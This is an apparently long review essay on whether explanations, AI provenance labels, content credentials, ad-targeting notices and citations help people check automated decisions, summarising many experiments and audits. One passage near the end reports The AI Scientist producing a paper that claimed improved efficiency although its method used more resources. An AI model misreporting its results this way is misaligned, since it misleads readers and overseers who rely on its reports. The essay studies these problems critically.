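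Hiding errors is hard to count as a benefit if people need to verify what a tool does. Suppose someone writes "I was terribly happy" and the tool colours "terribly" red. The colour exposes a mistake, so a good explanation should lower her opinion of the tool. If she sees only the gauge, she may think better of the tool, though it is just as inaccurate. Lower approval for the detailed version is therefore weak evidence that the detail made people worse off. Distraction is a better reason to keep the explanation simple, because a person who cannot attend to the colours gains nothing from them and may write less well.

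The best amount of detail may also depend on whether the result surprises people. *How Much Information?* (2016) describes a field experiment on peer grading, with three levels of explanation of how the system calculated the final grade. Students who got lower grades than they expected trusted the system less, unless it gave them some explanation of the process. A fuller explanation reduced their trust again. Here too, lower trust may have been reasonable, particularly if the extra information revealed a weakness in the grading.

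### A short label with more behind it

Springer and Whittaker's remedy is to start with simple feedback and let people reach the detail when they want it, which they call *progressive disclosure*. Designers also speak of *layered* explanations. For the lake picture, the first layer might read "AI info: one small edit. See why." One tap would open a panel with:

- the edit history of the file;
- a button to see fewer pictures of this kind, with a statement of how long the choice lasts;
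- a form for requesting a review.

The first layer would serve legibility, and the panel would serve the other functions. If Guo and Wei's predictions are right, this arrangement would not weaken any function.

Guesmi and colleagues built a working example called RIMA, which recommends Twitter posts to researchers. It infers their interests from their publications and posts, and displays them as a word cloud. Holding the pointer over a word shows where it came from, clicking on it highlights its appearances in the source, and a further step shows how the system calculated the interest. Each recommended post has similar layers of explanation, starting with a colour that links it to an interest and a score for how well it matches. A button marked "Why this tweet?" opens a chart comparing the post's keywords with the user's interests, and another button opens an explanation of the algorithm.

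Suppose a biologist sees that a recommender system lists "neural networks" among her interests because of one paper she co-wrote years ago. She now understands why the system keeps suggesting posts about AI, can check the inference against her paper, and can delete the interest so that it no longer affects her recommendations. The same evidence improves legibility, verifiability and control, so cases like this are the strongest support for the optimistic view.

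The evaluation, however, provides little evidence of how people would use the layers in ordinary life. Each of the 31 participants had published at least one scientific paper. The researchers asked them to examine every explanation closely, and the questionnaire alone took about 48 minutes on average. Participants' ratings of different levels of detail depended on whether the explanation was about their interests or the recommended post. The study could not establish how many people would have opened the second layer without being asked.

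Whether layering avoids a trade-off depends on what the screen showed before. Adding a panel behind an existing label removes nothing, but if a platform moves a record from the screen into a panel, people who never open the panel no longer see the record. The finished screens could look identical in both cases. Platforms can also call a design layered when the second layer contains little. Guo and Wei found that about half of all cues were behind a menu or panel, but few cues of any kind linked to a record.

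### Space, attention and the cost of a tap

The first layer has limited space. Balog and Radlinski suggest that their seven ratings may have moved together partly because a few hundred characters leave little room to tailor a text to one aim. They expect that longer explanations might give different results. If they are right, the ratings could move together less once people open a longer explanation.

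Layering handles the shortage of space fairly well, because one link takes up much less room than a record, a control and an appeal form. But people need to be able to tell from the link what is behind it. A photographer looking for an appeal may not tap a small "i", and a follower looking for evidence may expect "Learn more" to open a page of general policy.

Users' attention is harder to secure. Springer and Whittaker draw on a psychological theory that people judge most messages by quick impressions and examine them carefully only when they have a reason to. In their account, users of automated systems look closely when a result violates their expectations. The interviews with Facebook users in *To Explain Or Not To Explain* (2025) fit this pattern. The users wanted concise, non-technical explanations, especially when a recommendation was unfamiliar or unexpected.

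This is encouraging for layered designs, because people who are surprised have a reason to open the second layer. The photographer, who knows that her picture is real, will want to. Layered designs are less useful when a mistake doesn't surprise the person who sees it. A follower who already thinks the lake looks too blue to be real will take the "AI-generated" label as confirmation and scroll on without opening the edit history, which could have corrected him.

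We can put the decision to open a layer in the same terms as the maze experiments, in which people checked more when checking was easier or worth more. Let *p* be the chance that a person thinks the label is wrong, *v* the value to her of finding out, and *c* the cost of opening the panel and reading it. She has reason to open it if

*p* × *v* > *c*.

Suppose the follower thinks that 5% of these labels are wrong and that avoiding a mistake about this picture is worth 10 cents to him. Checking is then worth half a cent. If opening and reading the panel takes time and effort that he values at one cent, he will leave it closed.

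The follower's choice is sensible if his estimate is right. But if 20% of the labels are wrong, checking is worth two cents and he should have opened the panel. A short first layer can do harm if its confident wording makes people underestimate the chance of error, even when the evidence is only one tap away. Adding more to the panel will not help someone who sees no reason to open it. A first layer that expresses doubt, such as "may contain AI edits", could help if the doubt matches the real error rate, though people may stop noticing it if it appears on every picture.

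Low opening rates matter less when many people see the same label. Suppose 10,000 followers see the lake picture and one in 200 opens the panel. Fifty people will see the edit history, and if one in ten of them reports the mistake, the platform will get five reports. A single successful review would correct the label for everyone. A personalised reason such as "Because you watch cooking videos" has only one reader, and if she does not open the second layer, nobody else will check it. Layering therefore works better for public labels than for personal explanations, provided the platform acts on the reports.

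Some conflicts don't depend on the screen layout. If the biologist deletes "neural networks" from her interests, she changes her future recommendations, but she may also erase the evidence of why she got last week's. The designer can preserve verifiability by keeping a dated copy of the old profile. The photographer's edit history is harder to handle, because it might show a stranger's face that she removed before posting. Letting only a reviewer see the full history would protect the stranger, but the photographer's followers would then have to rely on the reviewer's account of it.

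## Whether provenance labels make readers check less or judge worse

Most people who see the photographer's lake picture will read the words "AI-generated" and scroll on without opening its edit history. When people rely on labels this quickly, they could doubt something true because it has a label, trust something false because it has none, or stop looking for evidence because the label seems to have settled the question.

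Researchers usually look for these harms by asking people what they believe. But a fall in belief is not a harm if the labelled post is false. A provenance label also covers only how someone made a picture or text, so it doesn't show whether the attached claim is true. People can illustrate a true story with an AI image or put a false caption on a real photograph.

### When people doubt what is true

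Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, tested a label on 3,861 adults from a random sample of British addresses, a better guide to the general public than the usual sample of online volunteers. Each participant read a news article about universal basic income, laid out like a page of BBC News. About half saw a statement at the end that ChatGPT had generated the article. They rated its accuracy 0.163 points lower on a five-point scale than the others did. They were also slightly less interested in the policy, but the label did not detectably change their support for it or their general concern about misinformation.

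This penalty may be smaller now than when the survey ran in mid-2024, when about half of the people asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI. About half of the participants first read a short explanation of generative AI, and the label's effect on perceived accuracy was 0.160 points smaller among them. That implies a penalty of roughly 0.24 points without the explanation and 0.08 with it. The researchers had predicted that the explanation would increase the penalty.

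Wang and colleagues did not compare true articles with false ones, so their experiment cannot show whether the label made people better or worse at telling the two apart. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues made that comparison with images in *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2026). In April 2025 they showed 24 social media posts to 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union. Twelve posts had AI-generated images and twelve had human-made ones, and each set had six true captions and six false ones. One group saw no labels, another saw "AI-Generated" on every AI image, and a third saw labels that were wrong for one post in three.

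Compared with the group that saw no labels, the two groups with labels did better on one kind of post and worse on two:

| Post | Correct judgements with labels |
|---|---|
| AI image, false claim | More |
| AI image, true claim | Fewer |
| Human-made image, false claim | Fewer |
| Human-made image, true claim | No clear difference |

People seem to have taken a label as a sign that the claim was false and a missing label as a sign that it was true. The effects were small. When a false claim came with an AI image, labelling the image raised the chance of a correct judgement from 82.1% to 84.9%.

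To measure how well people told true claims from false ones, the researchers used a standard score from psychology,

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

where *H* is the share of true claims that a person accepts, *F* is the share of false claims that she accepts, and *z* converts each share to a position on the normal curve. Someone who accepts true and false claims equally often scores zero. The average was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. For a person with no leaning towards either answer, that is the difference between getting about 59% and about 58% right. Labels therefore made people judge slightly worse, by a margin that only just passed the usual test for chance (*p* = 0.046).

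The design of the experiment partly explains the loss. AI images accompanied true claims exactly as often as false ones, so the label contained no information about truth, and anyone who relied on it was likely to lose as much on the true claims as they gained on the false ones. The researchers could not find enough real examples of true claims with AI images on fact-checking sites, so they had to rewrite captions to create more.

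A real feed may have a different mix of true and false claims. Suppose a label leads people to reject an extra 3% of the claims that carry it, whether true or false. If 80 of 100 labelled claims are false, people will correctly reject 2.4 more false claims and wrongly reject 0.6 more true ones, so they judge more claims correctly overall. If 80 are true, they judge fewer correctly. As honest publishers use more AI images, the label becomes a poorer guide to whether a claim is false, even if every label is accurate.

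Results from other experiments differ on whether labels affect belief in the claim itself. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments with 11,044 people, in which labels on political news posts lowered belief even in true claims. In two experiments on political images, *It Works When It Works* found that labels changed people's views of how an image was made but not of whether it was truthful. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) found no loss of persuasiveness among 1,601 Americans. The experiments used different material, and participants answered different questions. Someone can doubt a picture but still believe the story that goes with it, and can be persuaded by an argument regardless of who wrote it.

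Labels can also fail to create doubt where it would be useful. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments with 673 people in total. Participants watched a deepfake (a realistic AI-made video) of someone appearing to confess to a crime or a moral transgression. The video still influenced them even when they had received an explicit warning that it was fake. The Debrief describes a worse result from a study of more than 400 people in the *Journal of Science Communication*, in which labels made false science posts more credible and correct ones less credible.

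Some of the doubt about true content would exist without labels. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, showed 2,870 British adults the same article with either a news agency's photograph or a matching AI image. Many people thought the real photograph was synthetic. Demand for the outlet's newsletter and ratings of its quality were about 10 percentage points lower among people who believed the image was AI-made, even when it was real. The researchers could not assign those beliefs at random, and people who already distrust an outlet may be more likely to suspect its pictures. If readers already suspect real photographs, a platform that reliably labelled AI images, and only those, might reassure them.

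### What people infer from a missing label

Psychologists noticed a similar problem with fact-checking. When a platform puts warnings on some false stories, readers may assume that stories without warnings have passed a check. Gordon Pennycook and his colleagues called this the *implied truth effect*.

Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, looked for the same effect with AI labels. They showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, six with real news photographs and six with AI-generated or AI-altered images. Two groups saw three of the AI images labelled either "AI-generated" or "Misleading", and a control group saw no labels. Participants judged whether the events in the pictures had really happened. Labels lowered the perceived authenticity of AI images by about 0.27 standard deviations and raised that of unlabelled images by roughly 0.05.

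Some of that gain was justified. Six of the 12 images involved AI, and three of those six were labelled, which left three AI images among the nine without labels. Someone who knew this should have trusted the unlabelled images more, because the chance that any one of them was fake had fallen from a half to a third. If all nine gained equally, the extra trust was right for the six real photographs and wrong for the three fakes. The harm is that those three fakes became a little more believable because the platform hadn't labelled them.

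Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that when AI images carried labels, people became more likely to believe false claims that came with human-made pictures. Inferring that a claim is true because its picture has no label is harder to defend. A photograph of one flood with a caption about another is still a real photograph, so a platform would be right not to label it as AI-generated, and better detection would not help. The researchers suggest that people may have expected the platform to label all false claims, or that the labels drew their attention away from older forms of deception. They also note that an earlier experiment with headlines found no such spillover, so the effect may depend on the medium.

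### Whether a label replaces checking

These experiments measured beliefs, which don't show how carefully someone checked, if at all. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring checking itself. They recruited 40 people to read short news articles that ChatGPT had edited or largely written. In the first of three sessions, the articles carried no notice. In the other two, one group saw a single line about the use of AI, and another group saw a paragraph that described what the AI tool had done, said that human editors had reviewed the article, and gave an address for reporting errors.

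After each article, participants could use a token to see its source. They believed tokens were limited, so using one seemed to mean giving something up.

| | No notice | One line | Paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens spent per article | 0.309 | 0.415 | 0.459 |
| Trust in lifestyle articles (out of 15) | 9.9 | 10.2 | 9.2 |
| Trust in political articles (out of 15) | 10.6 | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| Would subscribe to the outlet | 50% | 44% | 28% |

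People looked up sources more often when they saw a notice. If notices replaced checking, we would expect the opposite. The longer notice also lowered trust in lifestyle articles. Prajod and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between trust and transparency. But trust is not one of the four functions, and a reader who trusts an article less and checks it more may be behaving sensibly.

The result is weak evidence that the notices caused the checking. The session without notices always came first, so participants had more practice with the tokens by the time they saw the notices. In interviews, eight said they had used a token because they had reached the last article, and four because they wanted to see how the system worked. More people mentioned interest in the topic (22) than trust (19) as a reason for looking up a source. A token also revealed only the news organisation's logo and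 the original story's headline, which showed where the article came from but not whether the AI tool had introduced a mistake.

Although the researchers had told participants in the laboratory to read the notices, six of the 40 said afterwards that they had not noticed or read at least one. The researchers left these six out of the analysis. A notice cannot replace or prompt checking if people do not see it.

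Höltervennhoff and colleagues had considered the more hopeful possibility that labels might remind people to think harder about every post. If so, people would have judged all kinds of claims more accurately, but they did not. Labels also didn't change how confident people felt. This counts against the idea that labels encourage scrutiny, but it doesn't show that they reduce it, since people scrolling through 24 posts may have checked little with or without labels.

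In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026) recorded the eye movements and brain activity of 30 people as they viewed real and AI-generated faces with a correct label, a wrong label or none. People looked at labelled faces in more, shorter glances, but not for longer overall. A brain response that researchers associate with reconsidering an image was stronger for wrongly labelled faces than for unlabelled ones. So the labels did not simply make people stop paying attention to the faces. But the researchers conclude that viewers had little basis for rejecting a wrong label, because the faces gave no reliable sign of their origin.

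Testing for a trade-off between legibility and verifiability requires asking people to find out whether something is genuine and comparing how well they do with and without a label. None of these experiments did this. None of them counted complaints or appeals either, so Guo and Wei's prediction that an always-visible provenance label lowers contestability is still untested.

### A label compared with a display of evidence

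A label might help more if it showed what supports a text instead of who or what wrote it. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes *provenance density*, a measure of how much outside evidence supports the claims in a text. A panel beside the text shows the result, such as "5/5 Claims Verified", and names some sources.

They tested the panel on 81 people without expert knowledge of the topics. Each read three short summaries, one about silk, one about matcha tea and one about quantum computing. Some were true, and the researchers had fabricated others in the same polished style, with details such as an invented Chinese dynasty. Each person saw one summary with no signal, one with a "Made with AI" label and one with the panel, and rated each from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). The table gives the average ratings and the topics behind each:

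| Signal | Fabricated text | True text | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.28 (silk, matcha) | 5.78 (quantum) | −0.50 |
| "Made with AI" label | 5.04 (quantum) | 6.70 (silk, matcha) | +1.66 |
| Evidence panel | 3.93 (matcha) | 8.08 (silk, quantum) | +4.15 |

The label appears to have helped. Without a signal, people could not tell fabricated summaries from true ones, but with the label they rated the true ones 1.66 points higher than the fabricated ones. They also rated true summaries higher with the label (6.70) than without it (5.78). This contradicts Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the label imposes a "transparency penalty", meaning that readers mark down accurate text once they learn that AI produced it. True summaries scored higher still with the evidence panel, which makes the label less helpful than the panel but not harmful.

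Differences in topic undermine both readings. Every true summary without a signal was about quantum computing, and every true summary with the label was about silk or matcha. For the fabrications it was the other way round. If people found the quantum summaries harder to believe, the label would appear to improve their judgement even if it did not.

We can work out how large that difference would have to be. Suppose that people rate true texts *g* points higher than fabricated ones, with or without the label, and rate quantum texts *t* points lower than the others. The gap without a signal is then *g* − *t*, and the gap with the label is *g* + *t*:

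*g* − *t* = −0.50
*g* + *t* = 1.66

This gives *g* = 0.58 and *t* = 1.08. If the label also lowers every rating by 0.16 points, this account matches all four averages exactly. The match does not show that the account is right, because the account has as many adjustable numbers as averages to match. But we cannot tell from the averages whether the label improves judgement or only lowers every rating slightly. If the three groups were equal in size, the average for labelled fabricated text comes from 27 people reading one summary.

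The result for the evidence panel is more robust. If silk and matcha are equally believable, the same adjustment for topic would raise its gap from 4.15 to about 4.7. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not fully separate topic from condition and call for an experiment that does.

A different limitation of the panel is that it was always correct. The researchers set it by hand, giving full marks to every true summary and none to any fabrication, because they wanted to know whether people would use a reliable signal. People clearly did, but a participant could have judged every summary perfectly by reading only the panel. The ratings don't show whether anyone checked a claim, so the experiment is better evidence that people trusted the panel than that they verified the text.

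A platform would have to produce that verdict automatically. Zhang and colleagues built a program to do this, using the score

*D* = (1 − *P*) × tanh(⅕ Σ *W*<sup>1.2</sup>).

The program splits a text into claims and searches the web for each. *W* measures the evidence for one claim, based on the reputation of the websites found and how many of the claim's key names appear in the search results. The sum runs over all the claims, and the tanh function keeps the total below 1. To measure inconsistency, the program asks the language model the same question five times. *P* is the share of pairs of answers that contradict each other. A text with five claims, each with one fully matching result from a highly trusted site, scores 0.76 if the repeated answers agree.

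The researchers then audited the program on 200 answers from a language model, 41 of which another model classified as false. They report the AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores better than a randomly chosen false one. Random guessing would give 0.5. The AUC was 0.47 for evidence density alone, 0.60 for the consistency check alone and 0.54 for the full score. Density did even worse on questions about recent events (0.28), though only three of those answers were false.

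Zhang and colleagues point out that the web contains plenty of apparent support for popular misconceptions. The matching rule probably makes this worse because it checks whether a page mentions the same names, not whether it agrees with the claim. A page that debunks a myth about Napoleon is likely to mention the same people as the myth, so the program may count it as support.

The score also adds up the evidence for each claim without dividing by the number of claims, so a long text can outscore a short one with equally good support. Answers on settled topics scored 0.79 on average and ran to 98 words, while answers about recent events scored 0.64 and ran to 54. The researchers take the gap in scores as a sign that the score reflects how settled a subject is, but the difference in length may also explain it.

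A panel based on evidence density alone would have been about as likely to favour a false answer as a correct one. People in the experiment gave the panel so much weight that an unreliable version could do more damage than a plain label. Zhang and colleagues did not test how people respond to a false text with a reassuring panel, but name this as a next step.

### Labels on real platforms

In experiments, researchers decide which items carry labels. Platforms have to find the AI content first. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, tested how well they do this by making 17 realistic images and videos with ten AI tools and uploading them to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in September 2026. Fifteen of the files contained detectable marks of their origin. After 24 hours, the platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads:

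| Platform | Uploads labelled |
|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 |
| X | 7 of 17 |

The researchers also examined 400 posts found on these platforms with search terms such as "flood" and "war". They identified 43 as deepfakes, of which only 14 (33%) had a platform label. In this sample, the absence of a label lowers the chance that a post is a deepfake only from about 11% (43 of 400) to about 8% (29 of the remaining 386). That justifies slightly more trust in an unlabelled post, but it would be a mistake to treat the missing label as proof that the post is authentic. These figures come from a few search terms in one month and are not rates for whole platforms.

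Labels can also be hard to find. On Instagram, 40% of the AI labels that Rijsbosch and colleagues recorded appeared only in the post's description, one or two taps away. On YouTube, 18% did.

Wrong labels are harder to count than missing ones, because an auditor needs to know how each picture was made. Five posts in the researchers' sample carried an AI label although the annotators had found no clear sign of AI. The platforms may have mislabelled genuine pictures or caught fakes good enough to fool experts. A follower who sees the lake picture is even less able to tell whether its label is wrong, since she has less time and training than the annotators.

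The photographers who complained to Meta in 2024 had reason to worry about what viewers would conclude. *It Works When It Works* found that people saw less human involvement in an image when it was labelled, whether or not AI had made it. Participants in Höltervennhoff's experiment still relied on labels when a third of them were wrong. Many suspected mistakes, but their suspicions were not very reliable. Even in the group with perfectly accurate labels, 67.3% thought they had seen unlabelled AI images.

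*Content credentials* could make such labels checkable. These are signed records inside a file that can list the tool that made it, its author and any later edits. Most follow C2PA, a standard named after the industry coalition that wrote it. For the lake picture, a credential could show that it came from a camera and that a retouching tool then made one small change. Anyone with suitable software could confirm that nobody had altered the record since it was signed.

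But screenshots remove credentials, and so do many platforms. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their test files again, most of the original marks had gone, except for hidden ones that OpenAI's and Google's own tools could read. A platform can therefore read a credential when someone uploads a picture, display a label based on it, and then discard the credential. Viewers see the label but lose the evidence behind it, much as in the invented design where a label replaced the edit history. The label does not cause that loss, and a platform could avoid it by keeping the credential. TikTok already adds a mark recording its own labels to the files that users download.

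Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, define the durability of such a signal as the chance that somebody can still recover it after a file has taken a typical route, given that it was recoverable at the start. If each repost preserved a mark 80% of the time, independently of the others, the mark would survive three reposts only about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). Once the mark is gone, platforms have to guess from the image itself. DRCT, a detector in Jia and colleagues' comparison, classified 89.6% of images correctly overall but only 64.3% of those that had been re-digitised (turned back into a new digital file).

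A complete credential still has limits because, as Jia and colleagues stress, a valid record can document a file's history without establishing that the event in the picture took place. Someone could photograph a staged scene or put a false caption on a documented photograph. In *Unspectacular Feed*, LeeYouk and Karahalios (2026) built a feed in which creators disclose their source images, their prompts and the regions that AI altered. The 15 viewers who tried it used these records, but thinking well of the disclosure did not consistently lead them to trust what the image depicted. The study is small, but the viewers' caution was appropriate for the reason Jia and colleagues give.

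A mark can also keep its appearance after its meaning has changed. Twitter used to put a blue tick beside the names of prominent accounts after checking who ran them. In November 2022 it began selling the tick to subscribers, and it continued to do so after renaming itself X in 2023. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, partly over the tick. The Commission found it deceptive because anyone could pay for "verified" status without X meaningfully checking who ran the account. The Act does not require platforms to verify their users, but in the Commission's view it forbids them from falsely claiming to have done so.

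Readers lost verifiability and got no new information from the tick in return, so this was not a trade-off. The tick also shows better than most AI labels how a cue can make people worse at judging, because people had learned to rely on it while it was reliable. Nobody could tell from the symbol alone that the company had changed the procedure behind it.

### The EU's labelling duties

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has imposed two relevant duties since 2 August 2026. Companies that provide generative AI systems must put machine-readable marks in the systems' output. Organisations and professionals who use AI to make a deepfake must visibly disclose that it is artificial. Systems already on the market had a four-month grace period, which has now ended. People acting in a purely personal capacity are exempt from the duty to disclose, and Rijsbosch and colleagues point out that this exemption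 could cover a large share of social media users.

The Commission's guidelines of July 2026 deal with some of the confusion over retouched photographs. Standard edits such as cropping, colour adjustment and minor technical corrections do not count as AI manipulation, but changes to the substance of a picture, such as removing objects, do. Removing a speck of dust from the lake picture would presumably be a minor correction. If the photographer had removed a person from the shore, the picture could count as a deepfake, because it would falsely appear to be authentic.

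The visible disclosure makes an image's origin legible, while the machine-readable mark gives platforms and investigators something to check. Both duties apply to the companies and people who generate content, not to platforms that only display it. Platforms fall under the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest ones to reduce systemic risks and lists prominent labels on deepfakes as one possible measure. The Act does not make labels compulsory or prescribe how they should look. The Commission's guidelines on elections recommend that labels survive when people reshare content, but most of the platforms in the September test did not write their labels into the files that users could download.

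## Whether fluent reasons and citations make errors harder to find

A label such as "AI-generated" states what a platform decided. A sentence such as "You are seeing this ad because you like video games" also gives a reason, and readers may feel there is nothing left to find out. Guo and Wei predicted that a personalised reason with no supporting record makes a decision harder to check. Researchers have good evidence that the reasons platforms give for showing ads are often incomplete. They know much less about how those reasons affect readers, and the best evidence comes from experiments with language models.

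### Advertisements with known targets

Facebook introduced its "Why am I seeing this ad?" notice in 2014. A user who opens the notice cannot tell whether it is complete, because only Facebook and the advertiser know how they selected her. In 2018, Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues avoided this problem in *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* by becoming advertisers.

The researchers recruited 35 people to install a browser extension that recorded the Facebook ads each participant saw and the notice attached to each ad. They then bought ads targeted at members of this group, using characteristics that Facebook had listed for each person. Of their 135 campaigns, 96 reached at least one of the 35. The researchers could then compare the notices on these ads with the characteristics they had actually selected.

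Most notices had two parts. One began "One reason you're seeing this ad" and named a characteristic. The other began "There may be other reasons" and gave an age range, a gender and a location.

The researchers ran 79 campaigns that combined two or three characteristics, and no notice gave more than one as the reason. When two characteristics were of the same type, the notice always showed the more common one. For example, an ad aimed at people interested in both video games (915 million users) and photography (659 million) came with a notice about video games. When the types differed, Facebook seemed to follow a fixed order, with demographic facts first, then interests, then customer lists, then behaviour.

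In The Conversation, the researchers described an ad they had aimed at a list of email addresses, with interests in photography and Facebook as secondary criteria. The notice to recipients listed only their interest in Facebook, which they shared with 1.3 billion other people.

That reason was true but explained very little. If the list had 1,000 addresses, requiring an interest in Facebook would exclude almost nobody on it, so the list would almost entirely determine who could see the ad. A recipient who checked the stated reason would find it correct and still not know that the advertiser had her email address. Andreou and colleagues warn that an advertiser could hide a sensitive characteristic by adding a very common one, such as using Facebook on a mobile device. According to Quartz, Facebook replied that its review of ads before they run is meant to catch advertisers who try this.

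The other part of the notice could be entirely wrong. In 65 campaigns the researchers chose no location, yet in every notice Facebook suggested that they might want to reach people near the recipient's current location. Because Facebook wrote "may", Andreou and colleagues call these notices misleading rather than incorrect.

### When a model chooses the audience

Advertisers now often let the platform choose their audience. Meta's Advantage+ tools, for instance, use AI to find people likely to respond. In *Why am I Still Seeing This*, Castleman and Korolova (2024) looked for effects of this change on the notices that tell Facebook users why they are seeing an ad. They collected 3,868 ads from 201 people and picked out the local ones, such as ads that listed a nearby address or phone number. Of the notices on these local ads, 67% gave only generic facts, such as being an adult in the United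 States, although we would expect them to mention the area or something the person had done. Castleman and Korolova suspect that Advantage+ is responsible, but they could not tell which advertisers had used it.

If they are right, a notice can describe the advertiser's choices completely and still leave out why the ad reached a particular person. For example, a dentist in Ohio might ask Meta to show her ad to adults anywhere in the country. The system might then learn that only people who live near her practice click on the ad, and show it to them. The notice would correctly say that she wanted to reach adults in the United States, but it would not mention what the system learned.

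Better explanations of why people see particular ads would be hard to write. Cai, Shenoy and Gupta, who built an explanation system for ads at Meta, report that the company's models make unintuitive connections between people's activity and the ads they see. The system also had to produce an explanation within one or two seconds. Any explanation short enough for a notice will probably simplify what such a model did.

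The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to give users "meaningful information" about the main parameters behind each ad. The most recent audit, *A Year Under the DSA* (Benzaamia, El fraihi and colleagues, 2026), analysed 48,511 of the resulting notices, which volunteers in Germany had collected with a browser extension. It classed a reason as precise if it gave both the type of characteristic and its value ("aged 18–24") and as broad if it gave only the type ("based on your age").

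| Platform | Precise reasons |
|---|---|
| Instagram | 99.6% |
| Facebook | 98.6% |
| X | 76.8% |
| YouTube | about 1% |

Meta does well on this measure, but a precise reason can still be incomplete. A notice might give the exact age range an advertiser chose but omit that the advertiser also targeted people interested in debt relief. Benzaamia and colleagues tested the accuracy of the notices only on YouTube.

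For that test they created four new profiles: one logged out, one with personalised ads off, one with personalised ads on but search history off, and one with both on. They ran the same 60 searches with each profile, such as "Rent a car", and recorded the ads that followed. Eleven ads appeared for all four profiles. With both settings on, YouTube's explanation included search terms among the reasons. For the other three profiles, it gave only the time of day and general location.

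Three of the four profiles received an incomplete reason, unless Google had chosen the same 11 ads in different ways for different profiles. The omission could easily mislead someone who had turned off personalised ads into thinking that her searches no longer affected which ads she saw. Eleven ads are too few to show how often this happens.

The Act also requires the largest platforms to keep public archives of the ads they run, so a user could in principle look up an ad and compare the entry with her notice. But Google's archive omitted 46.5% of the targeting attributes that Google showed to users, and X's omitted 28.9%. Meta's archive lists only demographic attributes and locations. All three archives list every attribute as the advertiser's choice, although Benzaamia and colleagues found from their own test ads that the platforms had added some of them.

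In their audit, Guo and Wei counted a quarter of advertising cues as linked to a record. Users cannot confirm the reason in the notice from some of those records, so the figure probably overstates how much they can check.

None of these audits shows that the notices make people worse at checking. Before 2014, Facebook did not tell users why they saw an ad, and they had no way to find out. If they now have a partial reason and still cannot check it, verifiability has not fallen. It would have fallen if the notice led people to false conclusions they would not otherwise have drawn, such as that no advertiser had their email address. Researchers could test this by repeating the 2018 method, showing the notice to a random half of the people their ads reached, and asking everyone how they thought the advertiser had found them.

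### Reasons and sources from language models

Such an experiment is easier to run with a language model, because researchers can ask it questions with known answers and see which mistakes people accept. Sunnie Kim and colleagues did this in 2025 with 308 people, comparing answers with and without explanations, and with and without sources. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results. Explanations generally made people rely more on the model's answers, whether right or wrong. Sources reduced reliance on wrong answers and helped people rely appropriately on right ones. Inconsistencies within an explanation also signalled that an answer was unreliable.

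The experiment separated right answers from wrong ones, which matters because people's overall accuracy can rise even as they catch fewer errors. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and an explanation makes people 10 percentage points more likely to accept its answers, whether right or wrong. Their overall accuracy rises by 8 points, but they miss 10 more of every 100 wrong answers.

The result for explanations is therefore the most direct support for Guo and Wei's prediction about a reason with no record behind it. People who read the reason accepted more mistakes than people who did not, so the reason made them worse at catching mistakes rather than just failing to help. This trade-off looks at least partly avoidable, since sources had the opposite effect and a designer can supply both. Showing whether sources cancel the whole effect would require results for each combination of reasons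 and sources, and those results would probably vary with how easy the sources were to read.

### How often a citation supports its claim

Sources can help in this way only if they support the claims they accompany. In 2023, Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang checked the answers of four AI search engines. Citations fully supported about 52% of sentences, and about 75% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. The engines whose answers people found more useful also tended to have less accurate citations. Four products are too few to establish a general rule, but we would expect this pattern if users rewarded fluency and did not open the links.

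A later audit, DeepTRACE, examined deep research agents, which search for material on a topic and write a long report about it. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) reports that citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% across the systems audited. The two audits used different tasks and measures, so comparing their figures can't show whether accuracy has changed over time, and newer agents may do better.

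Even at the top of that range, a reader who checks only a few links can easily miss the bad ones. If 80% of a report's citations are good and the bad ones are scattered at random, someone who opens three has about an even chance of finding nothing wrong (0.8³ = 0.51), though a report with 20 citations would contain four bad ones on average. The same check would usually expose a system at the bottom of the range, because all three links would be good only about 6% of the time.

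Rasheed and colleagues trace part of the problem to how these systems find sources. The usual method looks for text on a similar topic, so a search for evidence that a treatment reduces a symptom will also return papers that mention both but found no benefit. Zhang and colleagues' evidence panel had a similar weakness because it counted matching names as support. A citation chosen this way can look right to a reader who recognises the title but does not open the paper.

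Some errors remain even when every link works. Rasheed and colleagues describe an evaluation of The AI Scientist, a program that designs experiments and writes papers about them. One of its tasks was to reduce the resources needed to train a neural network without losing accuracy. Its method increased accuracy but used more resources, so it failed the task, yet its paper reported improved efficiency. A reader could notice this only by comparing the conclusion with the original goal and the resource figures. An AI reviewer would not necessarily help, because such reviewers often see the same material as the writer and mainly check whether the paper is internally consistent.

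Rasheed and colleagues propose judging research agents on how many claims link to evidence, whether the evidence supports them, whether the report shows conflicting evidence, and how much effort an audit takes. They support these measures with other researchers' results but do not test the measures on readers. Measuring effort is sensible because people in the maze experiments checked more when checking was easier.

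### Evidence for every claim

PaperTrail aims to make such checking practical for scientists. It splits a language model's answer, and the papers the answer draws on, into separate claims. It then matches the two sets to show which of the answer's claims have support, which have none, and which of the papers' claims the answer left out. Ordinary citations do not reveal these omissions because they are attached only to statements in the answer.

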